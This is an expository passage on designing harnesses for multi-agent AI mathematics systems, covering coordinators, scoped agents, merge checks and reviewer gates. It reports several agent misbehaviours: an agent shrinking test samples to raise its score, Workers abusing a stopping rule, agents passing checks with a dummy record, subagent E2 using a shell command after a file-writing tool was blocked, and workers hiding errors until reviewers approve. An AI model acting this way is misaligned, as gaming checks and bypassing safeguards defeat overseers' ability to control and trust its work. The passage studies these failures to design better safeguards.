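Nobody can talk a program out of its rules, but a program also can't recognise a situation that its programmers did not foresee. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to STAR-PólyaMath. Its coordinator is a language model that remembers the whole run and may rewrite any part of the plan, as long as the Lean files compile and the original statements stay the same. Workers that fail must report what they tried and which facts they lacked. A worker that thinks a statement is false must supply a counterexample that it has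 checked in Lean.

One task was to construct a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, a question about whether certain systems of polynomials always have finitely many generators. The construction depends on an early choice of a curve. When two lemmas failed, the coordinator traced both failures to its first choice and picked a simpler curve. It threw out 22 lemmas, 19 of them already proved, kept the six that did not depend on the curve, and added 11 new ones. The team finished the proof 1.4 hours later. A harness rule against deleting proved lemmas would have prevented this revision, although such a rule would be right most of the time.

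Li and colleagues also built a version without a coordinator, which splits any lemma that it fails to prove into smaller ones. On the same task, it chose a wrong construction too and kept splitting lemmas until it gave up. On a set of 100 algebra problems, the versions compared as follows:

| Underlying model | Single agent | Automatic splitting | Maestro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 77 | 76 | 91 |
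| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 72 | 84 |

Automatic splitting made almost no difference, so most of the gain must come from what Maestro adds to it. These additions include the coordinator, the workers' diagnoses, and agents that look for entirely new approaches, so the gain can't be attributed to the coordinator alone.

Maestro can give its coordinator this much freedom because Lean checks the final proof. A bad decision wastes time and money, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem. STAR-PólyaMath has no such check, so if its agents abandon a correct argument for a convincing wrong one, the error can end up in the solution. That is a good reason to constrain its supervisor more tightly than Maestro's coordinator.

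The right amount of freedom also changes as models improve. Fuse started as a single agent with Lean tools. Asher and colleagues then gave it a fixed sequence of writing, reviewing and proving, partly because agents in early 2026 did not reliably finish long tasks. Once newer models could finish them reliably, they dropped the sequence and let the coordinator decide what to delegate and when, but kept the ban on writing proofs.

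## Limits on what each agent may see, change and decide

Banning a coordinator from writing proofs stops it from doing the workers' mathematics, but workers make mistakes too, and in a shared project one agent's mistake can spoil the work of many others. Designers can assume that every agent will sometimes be wrong and restrict each agent's scope to limit how far its errors spread. Zhang and colleagues built LeanMarathon, their harness for formalizing whole research papers, on this principle. Its agents produced complete Lean proofs of seven theorems from two 2026 papers on Erdős problems, with 258 lemmas and theorems in all.

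### LeanMarathon's four agents

A LeanMarathon project keeps all its mathematics in one Lean file, called the blueprint. Each lemma in it has a formal statement, the same statement in ordinary prose, a prose proof that cites the lemmas it uses, and either a Lean proof or a `sorry`. The agents have no other shared memory and communicate only by proposing changes to this file and filing issues, which are written reports of a fault.

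People supply the source proof and, in a separate file, the exact theorems to formalize. Four kinds of agent then work on the blueprint.

| Agent | Reads | May edit | Hands over | Failure to expose or contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprinter | Source proof, target theorems, blueprint | The whole first draft, with every proof left as a placeholder | The draft | A poor division into lemmas, so that one error affects many of them |
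| Target-Reviewer | Target theorems, blueprint | Nothing | An issue or a clean review | A formal target that differs from the intended theorem |
| Worker | Target theorems, blueprint | One lemma's prose and proof, and helper lemmas just before it | A Lean proof or an issue | A failed proof, or a proof of a wrongly stated lemma |
| Refiner | Source proof, target theorems, open issues, blueprint | The connected group of lemmas that a fault affects | A repair | Drift from the source, or a gap in the source |

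The Blueprinter tries to minimize the "repair radius", the number of statements that must change if one turns out to be wrong. For example, if 40 lemmas need the same numerical bound, it can state the bound in one lemma and cite that lemma in the others, so that a correction changes one statement instead of 40. If the Blueprinter notices a mistake in the source proof, it is not allowed to repair it and only has to isolate the doubtful step.

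For each target theorem, the Target-Reviewer compares the version people supplied, the prose in the blueprint and the Lean statement. In the factorial example, it would catch the restriction to n ≥ 8,000. It can't edit anything, so it can't resolve a mismatch by weakening the theorem. No Worker starts until its review finds no problems.

A Worker gets one lemma whose dependencies have already been proved. It first checks that the lemma matches its prose description and provides what later lemmas require, then looks for easy-to-check counterexamples, such as small or boundary cases. If the lemma passes, the Worker may correct the prose before trying to prove the statement in Lean, but it may never change the formal statement. If the proof needs helper lemmas, such as the small cases in the factorial example, the Worker must prove them itself and may not stop because one is missing.

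The Refiner has the widest scope, since a fault can affect several lemmas at once, but it may not edit finished proofs. If a proof still compiles after the repair, the Refiner must leave it unchanged. Otherwise, it must replace the whole proof with a placeholder for a Worker to fill. In the largest run, the Refiner removed 12 finished proofs under this rule, but the rule avoided doubt about whether a half-edited proof still worked.

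### The checks before a merge

Agents cannot change the main copy of the blueprint directly. They submit proposed changes, and a program runs seven checks on each before merging it. Four of the checks are bookkeeping, such as unique names and no missing prose. The other three guard against broken proofs and drift:

- The file must compile in Lean, and the only warning allowed is the one for `sorry`.
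- The lemmas cited in a prose proof must be exactly the ones that the Lean version depends on.
- Every lemma must be used by a later lemma or theorem. An unused lemma suggests that an agent has started building something the target theorems don't need.

When an agent reports that it is done, the harness looks up whether its change was merged. If the checks failed, the harness sends the agent the error log and does not let it stop. The agent therefore can't end its work by falsely reporting success.

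Each Worker had its own region of the file, so the harness could merge their changes in any order. Across all three runs, it merged 135 Worker changes, up to 16 from a single round, and none conflicted. In the run on a paper about a problem of Erdős and Graham, 44 of 58 Workers produced changes that passed and were merged.

The checks cover the blueprint's structure but not its meaning. Zhang and colleagues also tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which depends on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The harness barred agents from assuming the missing theorems as axioms. The agents represented a number field, a central object in the proof, by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed every check, but it proved nothing about number fields. The run then stalled because later steps needed the real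 objects.

### Repairing a wrong lemma

One of the faults LeanMarathon caught was in a published proof. The Erdős–Graham paper proves that certain infinite sums are irrational if a sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grows fast enough. One part of the proof compares aₙ with eⁿ. It picks a position R, called a peak, and finds the last position P before R where a_P < e^P. It then uses the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every n from P + 1 to R + 1.

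The choice of P guarantees this bound up to R − 1, and the definition of a peak guarantees it at R + 1, but nothing guarantees it at R. For example, let R = 10, P = 5 and a₁₀ = 20,000. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, the bound fails at n = 10, in the middle of the range where the proof uses it.

A Worker noticed the unjustified step and filed an issue. It could not change the statement and carry on, so the problem went to the Refiner, which could read the source proof. The Refiner weakened the lemma that selects P to allow P = R. In the example, P becomes 10, and the bound is needed only at n = 11, where it holds. The weaker lemma was enough for the rest of the argument and passed the checks, and the run went on to prove all four of the paper's target theorems.

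Most faults came from the translation into Lean. In the largest run, the Refiner attributed 26 of 32 faults to the blueprint and six to gaps in the source. One statement about a random process was too weak to be useful, because a process that never moves satisfied it. A Worker could have proved it in a few lines, and Lean would have accepted the proof.

### Separate workspaces in the MechMath Agent Team

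LeanMarathon's Workers edit different regions of the same file. In the MechMath Agent Team, Cao and colleagues separate the agents more completely by giving each subagent its own directory. A subagent can read the earlier files it needs but can write only in its own directory, and file-system permissions enforce this. Later agents cannot alter or delete what earlier ones wrote, so the project keeps a record of which agent produced each version.

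The agents exchange only files, with minimal background, and a result reaches other agents only after it passes validation and the coordinator approves it. With these limits, Cao and colleagues want to prevent a common problem in which one agent writes a false claim in a shared space, others cite it, and the repetition makes it look established.

Separate directories suit natural-language proofs and rough experiments, which no compiler can check as a whole. Separate directories also make failed attempts easy to discard. But two agents can write lemmas that don't fit together, and nobody finds out until someone combines them. In LeanMarathon, the shared file has to compile after every change, so mismatches between formal statements show up much sooner.

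### Ten commandments for a research agent

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for research in mathematics and machine learning that gives a general-purpose coding agent ten "commandments" in an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session.

Each commandment is a response to something an agent did. One forbids changing how results are evaluated, because an agent had reduced the number of test samples to save time, which improved its score. Another forbids dropping a method because of a crash. An agent had run out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale", but the cause was one unnecessarily large matrix. A third requires the agent to record every experiment, including failures, so that no result depends on the agent's context window.

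The last commandment is to verify before claiming. The agent must try to falsify its own results and label each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified. In mathematical projects, it must also look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. In one case study, an agent derived conditions for ruling out solutions to an optimization problem. It tested them on small instances where it could list every possibility, and found that it had reversed one of the bounds.

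Zimmer and colleagues word the rules so that people can check whether the agent has followed them, as with "change exactly one variable per experiment" rather than "be rigorous". They report that the rules improved their agents' behaviour, but give no measured comparison with agents that lacked them.

### Enforced and requested rules

A commandment is a request that the model reads along with the rest of its context. The model usually complies, but it may misread the rule, lose it in a summary or put another goal first. The fourth commandment requires the agent to finish every task that does not need the user. Yet one curve in Zimmer and colleagues' plots stops early because the agent found a different setting more promising and never ran the remaining experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations also acknowledged their instructions and later ignored them.

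The harness enforces a rule when its code prevents a violation or rejects the result. For example, even if a LeanMarathon Worker concludes that a lemma needs an extra condition, the editing tool blocks any change to the statement. Zimmer and colleagues also enforce some limits. Their agent runs in a sealed container, where it can't damage the rest of the computer, and programs can run tests automatically after it edits a file.

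An enforced rule can fail if it blocks only one way of doing what it forbids. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of E2, one of Claude's subagents in the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. E2 tried to save the outline of its report with a file-writing tool. The harness blocked the attempt and returned a message saying that subagents should return their findings as text and not write report files. About a minute later, E2 wrote nearly the same file with a shell command, which the harness allowed. It wrote all its later files the same way.

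E2's brief had told it to keep a report file, so it got round one instruction to follow another. This did no harm, and the files later let other agents check its proof. But a limit on one tool doesn't prevent an action if another tool can do the same thing. LeanMarathon prevents this by making the agents' environment read-only outside the restricted editing tool and rejecting any proposed change to a file other than the blueprint.

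Code can't enforce every rule that matters. It can check that an agent edited only lines 200 to 260, but not whether a dummy record fairly represents a number field. For rules like that, a designer has to rely on the model to comply or have someone else judge the result.

### When an agent sees too little

Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of LeanMarathon restricted its agents' access too tightly. Only the Blueprinter could read the source proof, so the Refiner had to make repairs from the blueprint alone and couldn't tell whether a faulty lemma came from the paper or from the translation. It invented new lemmas to get around each problem, and these took the blueprint further from the paper.

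The earlier version also had a poorly chosen stopping rule. Workers could declare a lemma impossible to formalize if they estimated that its proof would exceed a set number of lines. They used this rule to avoid formalizing lemmas, and filed issues in which they complained about length without naming any fault.

After about 12 days, that version had filed 137 issues and restarted the blueprint about eight times without proving any of the four theorems. People intervened twice to give the agents the source proof, but too late to rescue the run. The new version let the Refiner read the source and required Workers to name a concrete fault before stopping. It finished in about three days with 16 issues. Because both changes were made at once, their separate effects can't be determined from this comparison, but the Refiner's inventions are easy to explain by its lack of access to the source.

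### The attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

LeanMarathon's agents had a finished proof to follow, so each agent's task could be set in advance. Claude had no such proof when it attempted the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who started the attempt, left the choice of mathematics to the model.

Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner asked it to try again. In the second session, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which worked in much more depth and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic says Sumner's encouragement seems to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress.

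On the evening of August 3, Sumner asked for more ideas. Claude proposed seven and launched subagents on four. One of these subagents was E2. Its transcript covers three and a half hours and includes its brief, its files and summaries of its commands, but not its private reasoning. Claude annotated the transcript afterwards.

The zeros in the hypothesis are symmetric about a vertical line called the critical line, so any zero off the line has a partner at the same height on the other side. The hypothesis is that no such pairs exist. E2's brief was about the Weil form, an expression that can be computed either from the zeros or from the prime numbers. It becomes a matrix when restricted to a finite set of test functions. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue to this matrix, and each pair off the line contributes at most one positive and one negative.

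E2's brief was to bound the number of negative eigenvalues using primes alone, in the hope that this would limit the number of pairs off the line. The idea looked promising because an earlier subagent had reported between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues.

E2 read that subagent's report, notes and code. About 50 minutes into its run, before doing any computation of its own, it argued that those eigenvalues belonged to a different matrix. The correct matrix has no negative eigenvalues in any range a computer can reach, because all the zeros there are known to be on the line, so E2 wrote that "there is nothing to fit." It later ran computations with primes up to a million and found no negative eigenvalues.

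E2 kept going. At 23:48, an hour and a half after declaring the assigned route empty, it wrote out an argument that counted the *positive* eigenvalues. Let N be the number of zeros in some range of heights, P the number of positive eigenvalues, a the number of different zeros on the line and b the number of different pairs off it. Leaving aside small corrections at the edges of the range,

P ≤ a + b and N ≥ a + 2b.

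Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives a ≥ 2P − N. If there are 100 zeros and 75 positive eigenvalues, at least 50 zeros must be on the line.

The remaining step was to show that P is large. If a matrix's eigenvalues have a positive sum S and their squares sum to Q, at least S²/Q of the eigenvalues are positive. E2 could calculate both sums from the primes, and for large heights S²/Q approaches three quarters of N. At least half of the zeros would therefore be on the line, compared with a record of about 41.6%. A numerical test near height one million, using only primes, gave 0.757, where the theory predicted 0.750.

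E2 listed ways the result could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new", and returned the verdict "PARTIAL" with a request for referees instead of announcing a theorem. Claude, as coordinator, told Sumner that "my prior is that it's wrong" and assigned three subagents to attack different steps. The argument survived, but other agents had to fix a faulty normalisation in its write-up. The next morning, Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔", and a follow-up run reached that figure by replacing the estimate S²/Q with a sharper one. The published bound is 67.2%.

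Before the announcement, subagents searched for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and checked 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied and validated the paper, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to formalize the proof in Lean. Anthropic stresses how much the proof owes to earlier mathematicians, who had already shown that part of the argument doesn't need the hypothesis.

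### What a strict scope would have cost

Under the rules for a LeanMarathon Worker, E2 would have stopped after 50 minutes and filed an issue to report that its task rested on a mistake. That report would have been correct and useful, and the brief allowed "EMPTY" as an answer. Stopping then would have saved less than three hours of one agent's time.

The positive-eigenvalue argument might then never have appeared. The coordinator could have thought of it after reading the report, but nothing in the brief suggests it. The brief did state the larger goal of proving that some fixed proportion of the zeros is on the line. That gave E2 a reason to continue after the suggested method failed, which an agent told only to count negative eigenvalues would not have had.

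E2 had also gone beyond its task before the change of direction. At 22:31, its first main script included a column for the share of eigenvalues that were provably positive, calculated from the same two sums that E2 used later. The brief hadn't asked for this column and the transcript contains no explanation for it, but it became half of the proof more than an hour later.

Access to other agents' files also mattered. The brief stated the earlier subagent's finding as fact, but E2 had the notes and code and could see what was wrong with the finding. Under a strict system of file handovers, an agent that received only a short summary might have spent the night trying to explain eigenvalues that had nothing to do with the problem.

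Zimmer and colleagues report a smaller case from machine learning. They asked an agent to find out why their method for removing weights from a language model kept failing, and to fix or replace it. The agent concluded that the method could not be fixed. But it had noticed that removing weights affected some parts of the network more than others, and it wrote a ten-line correction that made existing methods work considerably better.

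People publish successes like these more readily than failures. Anthropic has not said how many of the other 60 or so subagents left their assigned routes and found nothing. The agent that was asked for a detector in the shadow evaluations also changed direction, and its paper was rejected. One difference is that E2 reported on its assigned task first and marked the new result as a claim for others to test.

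How much harm a mistake does also depends on what the agent can change. E2 worked almost entirely in its own directory, so if its argument had been wrong, the team would have lost only a few hours and some referees' time. A similar mistake in a shared blueprint could have sent dozens of Workers to work on useless lemmas, much as the early Refiner did. This is a reason to let explorers read widely and choose their own methods, but strictly limit where they can write and what they can mark as proved.

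In E2's case, though, most of those limits were only requests. E2 had instructions to work in one directory, but near the end it also saved a note in the project's permanent memory, where later sessions would find it. In the note, E2 called the result "claimed" and wrote that it needed hostile refereeing. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the harness would have stopped E2 from writing "proved" instead.

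## Compulsory review by other models

E2 could save its note without any other agent's approval. A harness can instead make review compulsory, so that a draft counts as finished only after other models approve it. But this pushes the agent to keep changing the text until the reviewers stop objecting, which can happen while the text is still wrong.

### The gates in the AI co-mathematician

The AI co-mathematician, the Google DeepMind system behind the moving-sofa session, has two gates of this kind, one for code and one for the report that ends each workstream. Zheng and colleagues require code to pass its tests and get a reviewer's approval. The reviewer also has to check the answers that the tests expect, because the coding agent supplies the tests too. Suppose the agent writes a primality checker that tries divisors only up to 40, so it classifies 1681 as prime. If the agent copies that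 output into a test as the expected answer, the test will pass, and only a reviewer who works out that 1681 = 41 × 41 will catch the error.

Every reviewer has to approve the report at the report gate. The same reviewers review every round, so they can see whether a revision answers their earlier objections.

A coordinator that cannot get the reviewers' approval has to escalate, and the user sees that the report is unfinished. A report with a known gap can still be useful. For example, the mathematician Marc Lackenby saw how to fill a gap that a reviewer agent had found.

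*ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter compulsory review in a system for applied mathematics. A verifier reads each proof together with the original problem, the lemmas already proved and the cited references. If it finds any fault, however small, it returns the proof to the prover with a list of issues, and this repeats until the proof passes. The verifier also rejects bounds that are true but too weak. For example, the average of 100 independent measurements, each with variance 1, has variance 1/100, but a cruder inequality shows only that the variance is at most 1. A checker that tested only whether each line was true would accept the cruder bound, which could ruin a theorem about how fast an error shrinks. He, Li and colleagues still warn that finished proofs may contain errors and need to be checked by people.

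### False agreement and endless review

Ordinary code enforces the rule in all these gates, but a model gives the verdict. Zheng and colleagues report two ways this goes wrong.

Reviewer-pleasing bias arises when an agent cannot fix a flaw but still has to satisfy the reviewers. Suppose, in the invented example, that the worker tries to prove that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The reviewer rejects the first draft because forty cases are not a proof. The next draft adds a correct argument that no value has a prime factor below 41, and the reviewer replies that larger factors are still possible. The worker then cites a theorem of Rabinowitsch, which connects formulas of this form with a property of the number 163. The theorem is real, but it guarantees primes only for n up to 39. A reviewer that checks only that the theorem exists and concerns this formula will approve the third draft, which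 is more learned than the earlier ones but reaches the same false conclusion.

Zheng and colleagues give no count of such cases. They add that people can find these arguments hard to untangle too.

In the other failure, the agents never agree. The worker revises, the reviewers reject, and over many rounds the worker invents more and more of its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues call this a "death spiral". A plausible cause is that the worker must answer every rejection with new text, even after it has run out of honest ideas. The theorem may be false, or the reviewers may keep rejecting a correct proof, and the harness can't distinguish the two cases. Zheng and colleagues have added safeguards but have not eliminated the problem. Early users have learned to recognise a workstream in this state and to trust its output less.

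Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, found similar problems in systems for Olympiad-style mathematics. They cite a test of an older system that revises each proof until its own grader accepts it. On 28 of 30 problems, this grader gave the final answer full marks in five independent calls, but a grader that had a human solution for comparison judged most of the answers completely wrong. They traced the first grader's errors to a loophole in its instructions. Repeating a check adds little if every repetition has the same loophole. In a run of their own, Dang and colleagues found one false approval. The system's verifier had passed a text five times in a row, even though the text included an explicit statement that it was not a complete solution.

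### Why resubmission finds a reviewer's blind spots

The worker removes the faults that the reviewer notices or rewrites the passages around them, and the faults that the reviewer misses stay in the text. Over many rounds, this becomes a search for a version that the reviewer can't fault. A correct proof is one such version, but if the worker can't find one, it may more easily reach a proof with a well-hidden error, even without intending to deceive.

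Repetition has an effect even if the worker learns nothing from the objections. Suppose, using invented figures, that one draft in five is right and a reviewer accepts 95% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so an accepted draft has about a 70% chance (190/270) of being right.

If the worker can submit each draft up to five times, wrong drafts stay wrong, and the reviewer judges each submission independently, the reviewer rejects a wrong draft all five times with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It therefore eventually accepts about 41% of the wrong drafts, along with practically all the right ones.

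| Submissions allowed | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Chance that an accepted draft is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 2 | 200 | 152 | 57% |
| 3 | 200 | 217 | 48% |
| 5 | 200 | 328 | 38% |
| 10 | 200 | 521 | 28% |

In the second round, the reviewer gets 10 right drafts and 720 wrong ones. It accepts 9 or 10 of the right drafts and 72 of the wrong ones, so a draft approved on the second attempt is right only about 12% of the time. A harness should therefore show the user how many attempts an approval took.

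The assumption that wrong drafts stay wrong is pessimistic, since workers do repair errors. If a worker repairs one in five of its rejected wrong drafts each round, five rounds produce about 573 accepted right proofs instead of 190, and about 71% of accepted drafts are right. Resubmission is then clearly worth allowing. Its value therefore depends heavily on how often workers repair errors and how often they only hide them, which Zheng and colleagues don't report. The repair rate is probably high for a slip in a lemma, and it is zero if the theorem is false.

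Real rounds are not independent either. A reviewer that rejected a draft for a good reason will probably reject it again if nothing has changed, which makes 38% too pessimistic. But each revision responds to the reviewer's last objection, so the figure could instead be too optimistic.

### How often reviewers are wrong

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two acceptance rates by having models judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked as valid or invalid. The proofs ranged from undergraduate to doctoral-exam level. The last column below applies each model's rates to the illustration, with one submission per draft.

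| Reviewer | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted draft is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Illustration* | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 28% |

The models would probably do better on ordinary drafts than these rates suggest, because Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which a checking model had given inconsistent verdicts. The models also date from the first half of 2026. Still, none of them comes close to the 10% in the illustration.

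GPT-5.5 accepted 112 incorrect proofs. About two thirds had errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps or false claims, and another fifth were incomplete or referred incorrectly to earlier steps. It also rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as conventional omissions or harmless notation. Such objections can prolong a review indefinitely, since the worker has no error to correct. If four independent reviewers each accepted correct proofs at GPT-5.5's rate and all had to approve, a correct proof would pass only 39% of the time.

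A reviewer can also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for a reason that matched the experts' analysis. So in about a quarter of its correct rejections, a worker would have received a misleading report. The worker might then rewrite a sound passage and resubmit the proof with the real error still in it.

Newer models find more errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, introduces MathErrataBench, a test on 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. The test contains 717 known issues, taken mainly from the preprint authors' later corrections. In one, a theorem gave the error as proportional to h⁴, where h is the step size, but the formula gives h³, so halving h divides the error by 8, not 16.

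GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8%, and the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. But GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in only 46% of the papers. It reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported 2 to 7, and the test does not penalise false alarms. As a compulsory reviewer, it would rarely miss a serious error in papers like these, but it might raise many objections that a worker could never satisfy.

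### Reviewers that share blind spots

The co-mathematician requires every reviewer to approve a draft, which counteracts the effect of resubmission. In the illustration, two independent reviewers would both accept a wrong draft only 1% of the time, and after five submissions an accepted draft would still be right about 84% of the time. If the two reviewers always agreed, the second would add nothing and the figure would be 38% again.

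Repeated runs of the same model seem to agree most of the time. Kong and colleagues trained their own checking model and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen. A single run accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and 23% of wrong ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. If the runs had been independent, the rates would have fallen to about 19% and almost zero. They fell only to 79.4% and 15%, so the runs must have given mostly the same verdicts. The extra runs still caught some wrong proofs while rejecting few additional correct ones.

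Different models miss the same issues less often, but they still miss some of the same ones. The ten other models on MathErrataBench together found 90 issues that GPT-6 Astra had missed, which is a good argument for mixing reviewers from several companies. But all eleven models missed 72 of the 717 issues. If each model had missed issues independently at its own rate, they would all have missed fewer than one.

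### Reviewers with no history

Zheng and colleagues' reviewer models keep a memory of earlier rounds, which helps them make sure a worker does what it said it would. But they have also read every defence of the argument, and a reviewer that has read a plausible explanation for a gap may stop noticing the gap.

Dang and colleagues deal with this by testing doubtful claims separately from the proof. When drafts stall, a model identifies the claims they depend on and writes each claim and its negation as separate problems. Solvers that have never seen the drafts try to prove both versions. If only one version is proved, later drafts can use the result. For the prime formula, a fresh solver would get the claim that some value of n² + n + 41 is composite, and could prove it by trying n = 40.

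With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 Olympiad-style problems. Without the separate claims it scored 34.3%, even though Dang and colleagues allowed it about 2.1 million tokens per problem, as much as the full system used on its hardest problem. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresh solvers and how much from stating the missing claims precisely. Competition problems are also known to have short solutions.

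In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof in ordinary language as a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. For each block, the reviewer sees the statements of earlier results but not their proofs. In one Olympiad solution, a lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later step used this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S have the same sign. This does not follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but contains elements of both signs. The error is much easier to notice when the two statements are side by side.

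They tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof's June round, in which the referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one pass over the blocks found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model read the whole proof at once. About a quarter of the reports were false alarms either way. Further passes over the blocks raised the figure to 71%, while further passes over the whole proof found almost nothing new. The test was small, and a model can accidentally repair or damage an argument while rewriting it into blocks.

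Replacing the reviewer each round is a weaker remedy. The illustration already assumes a new, independent judgement each round, and the share of accepted drafts that are right still falls to 38%. It may work better to keep one reviewer back until the others have approved, and never to send its objections to the worker. If this final reviewer has the same acceptance rates and judges independently, it accepts 190 of the 200 right drafts that survived five rounds and 33 of the 328 wrong ones, so an accepted draft is right about 85% of the time. The benefit disappears if the worker can revise and try the final reviewer again.

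### Limits on the number of rounds

A cap on rounds prevents endless review and leaves fewer chances to find the reviewers' blind spots. In the illustration, a limit of two submissions loses almost no correct drafts and keeps out more than half of the wrong ones that five submissions would let through. On real problems, a low cap would exclude some good proofs that pass only after many rounds, as Aletheia's successful answer to First Proof's Problem 7 did.

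What a system does when it reaches the cap matters as much as where the cap is set. The co-mathematician marks the work as unfinished. Dang and colleagues' system returns the best solution it has found, which makes sense in a competition that awards partial marks. In a research project, that solution would need to be clearly labelled as not having passed review.

A cap also affects how strict the reviewer should be. While rounds remain, rejecting a correct proof usually just leads to another attempt, but accepting a flawed one ends the work with a false proof. On solutions that humans had marked, Dang and colleagues' strict grader passed 17.2% of the flawed ones and failed 26.1% of the good ones. A variant that could also read three earlier attempts at the same problem came closer to the human marks overall, but it passed 26.9% of the flawed solutions and appeared to work less well inside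 the system.

### Rejecting whatever the checker cannot confirm

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) fails a proof unless the checker can confirm every step. Most reviewers instead approve a proof if they find no errors, so a wrong proof passes whenever the reviewer overlooks the mistake.

The checking agent splits the proof into small steps, all of which start as "open". For each step, it writes a more detailed version that reaches the same conclusion by the same argument. It lists what the step uses from the rest of the proof, what it uses from outside, and which trivial rules it relies on. Every outside result needs either a proof or a precise source, and the agent must explain why the result applies. It may not fix a step by substituting a different argument.

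A step becomes "verified" when its detailed version is complete and every outside result it uses has support. It becomes "flawed" only if the agent can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem used outside its conditions. The agent then reconsiders the fault, and the step becomes open again if the fault is only a quibble. The proof passes when every step is verified and fails when the agent confirms a flaw. It also fails if the agent resumes work five times in a row without verifying or subdividing any step, so the check can't run forever.

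For the last draft about n² + n + 41, the agent would have to write out Rabinowitsch's theorem exactly as the proof uses it. The theorem in the source covers only n up to 39, so the step could not be marked as verified.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from First Proof's February round, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The other approaches used GPT-5.4 or its coding version, Codex 5.4. The figures are averages over three trials.

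| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level checking | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The strict method accepted no invalid proofs, but it judged no more proofs correctly overall than plain sentence-by-sentence reading, because it caught one more invalid proof and rejected one more valid one. This is probably a good trade for a compulsory gate, since that invalid proof, one of Aletheia's answers to Problem 7, got past all three of the other methods. But the test included only ten invalid proofs, and a checker that accepts one invalid proof in five on average would still reject all ten about 11% of the time.

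The agent's strictness led it to reject three valid proofs. Two of them, for a problem about a positive semidefinite matrix, divided by the matrix's diagonal entries. The definition allows these entries to be zero, as in the matrix diag(0, 1). Specialists assume they are nonzero in this problem, but the agent did not know this convention. The third proof relied on a similar unstated assumption about a group, and the agent accepted the proof after Sun supplied the problem's conditions and a reference solution. A worker that knew the convention could answer such an objection by adding a sentence.

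The proofs and the experts' comments on them had been public for months, so the models may have seen both. Sun discarded any run whose log mentioned First Proof, but a model could still have learned the material in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from the published material, and if so, the models in the table could have too.

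All 21 proofs were also fixed texts, which no worker had revised in response to the checker's objections, so the test provides little evidence about reviewer-pleasing bias. Over repeated rounds of review, a worker should find it harder to get a false claim past this checker, which requires exact statements and sources, than past a general reader, but Sun has not tested how much harder.

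## Compulsory checking by a proof assistant

Resubmitting a wrong proof works only if the reviewer sometimes accepts wrong proofs. Lean's kernel almost never does, because it checks every step by fixed rules, regardless of how persuasive the text is.

A harness can let an agent submit a Lean proof thousands of times without making an eventual acceptance less trustworthy. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so checking the proof can miss a mistake in the statement itself.

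### What an accepted proof establishes

An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows an element to be picked from any nonempty collection. The third makes objects equal when a construction groups them together, just as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a clock. Hales notes that ordinary set theory can be encoded in the kind of logic Lean uses. With an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, a version of that logic can also be encoded in set theory. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's foundations.

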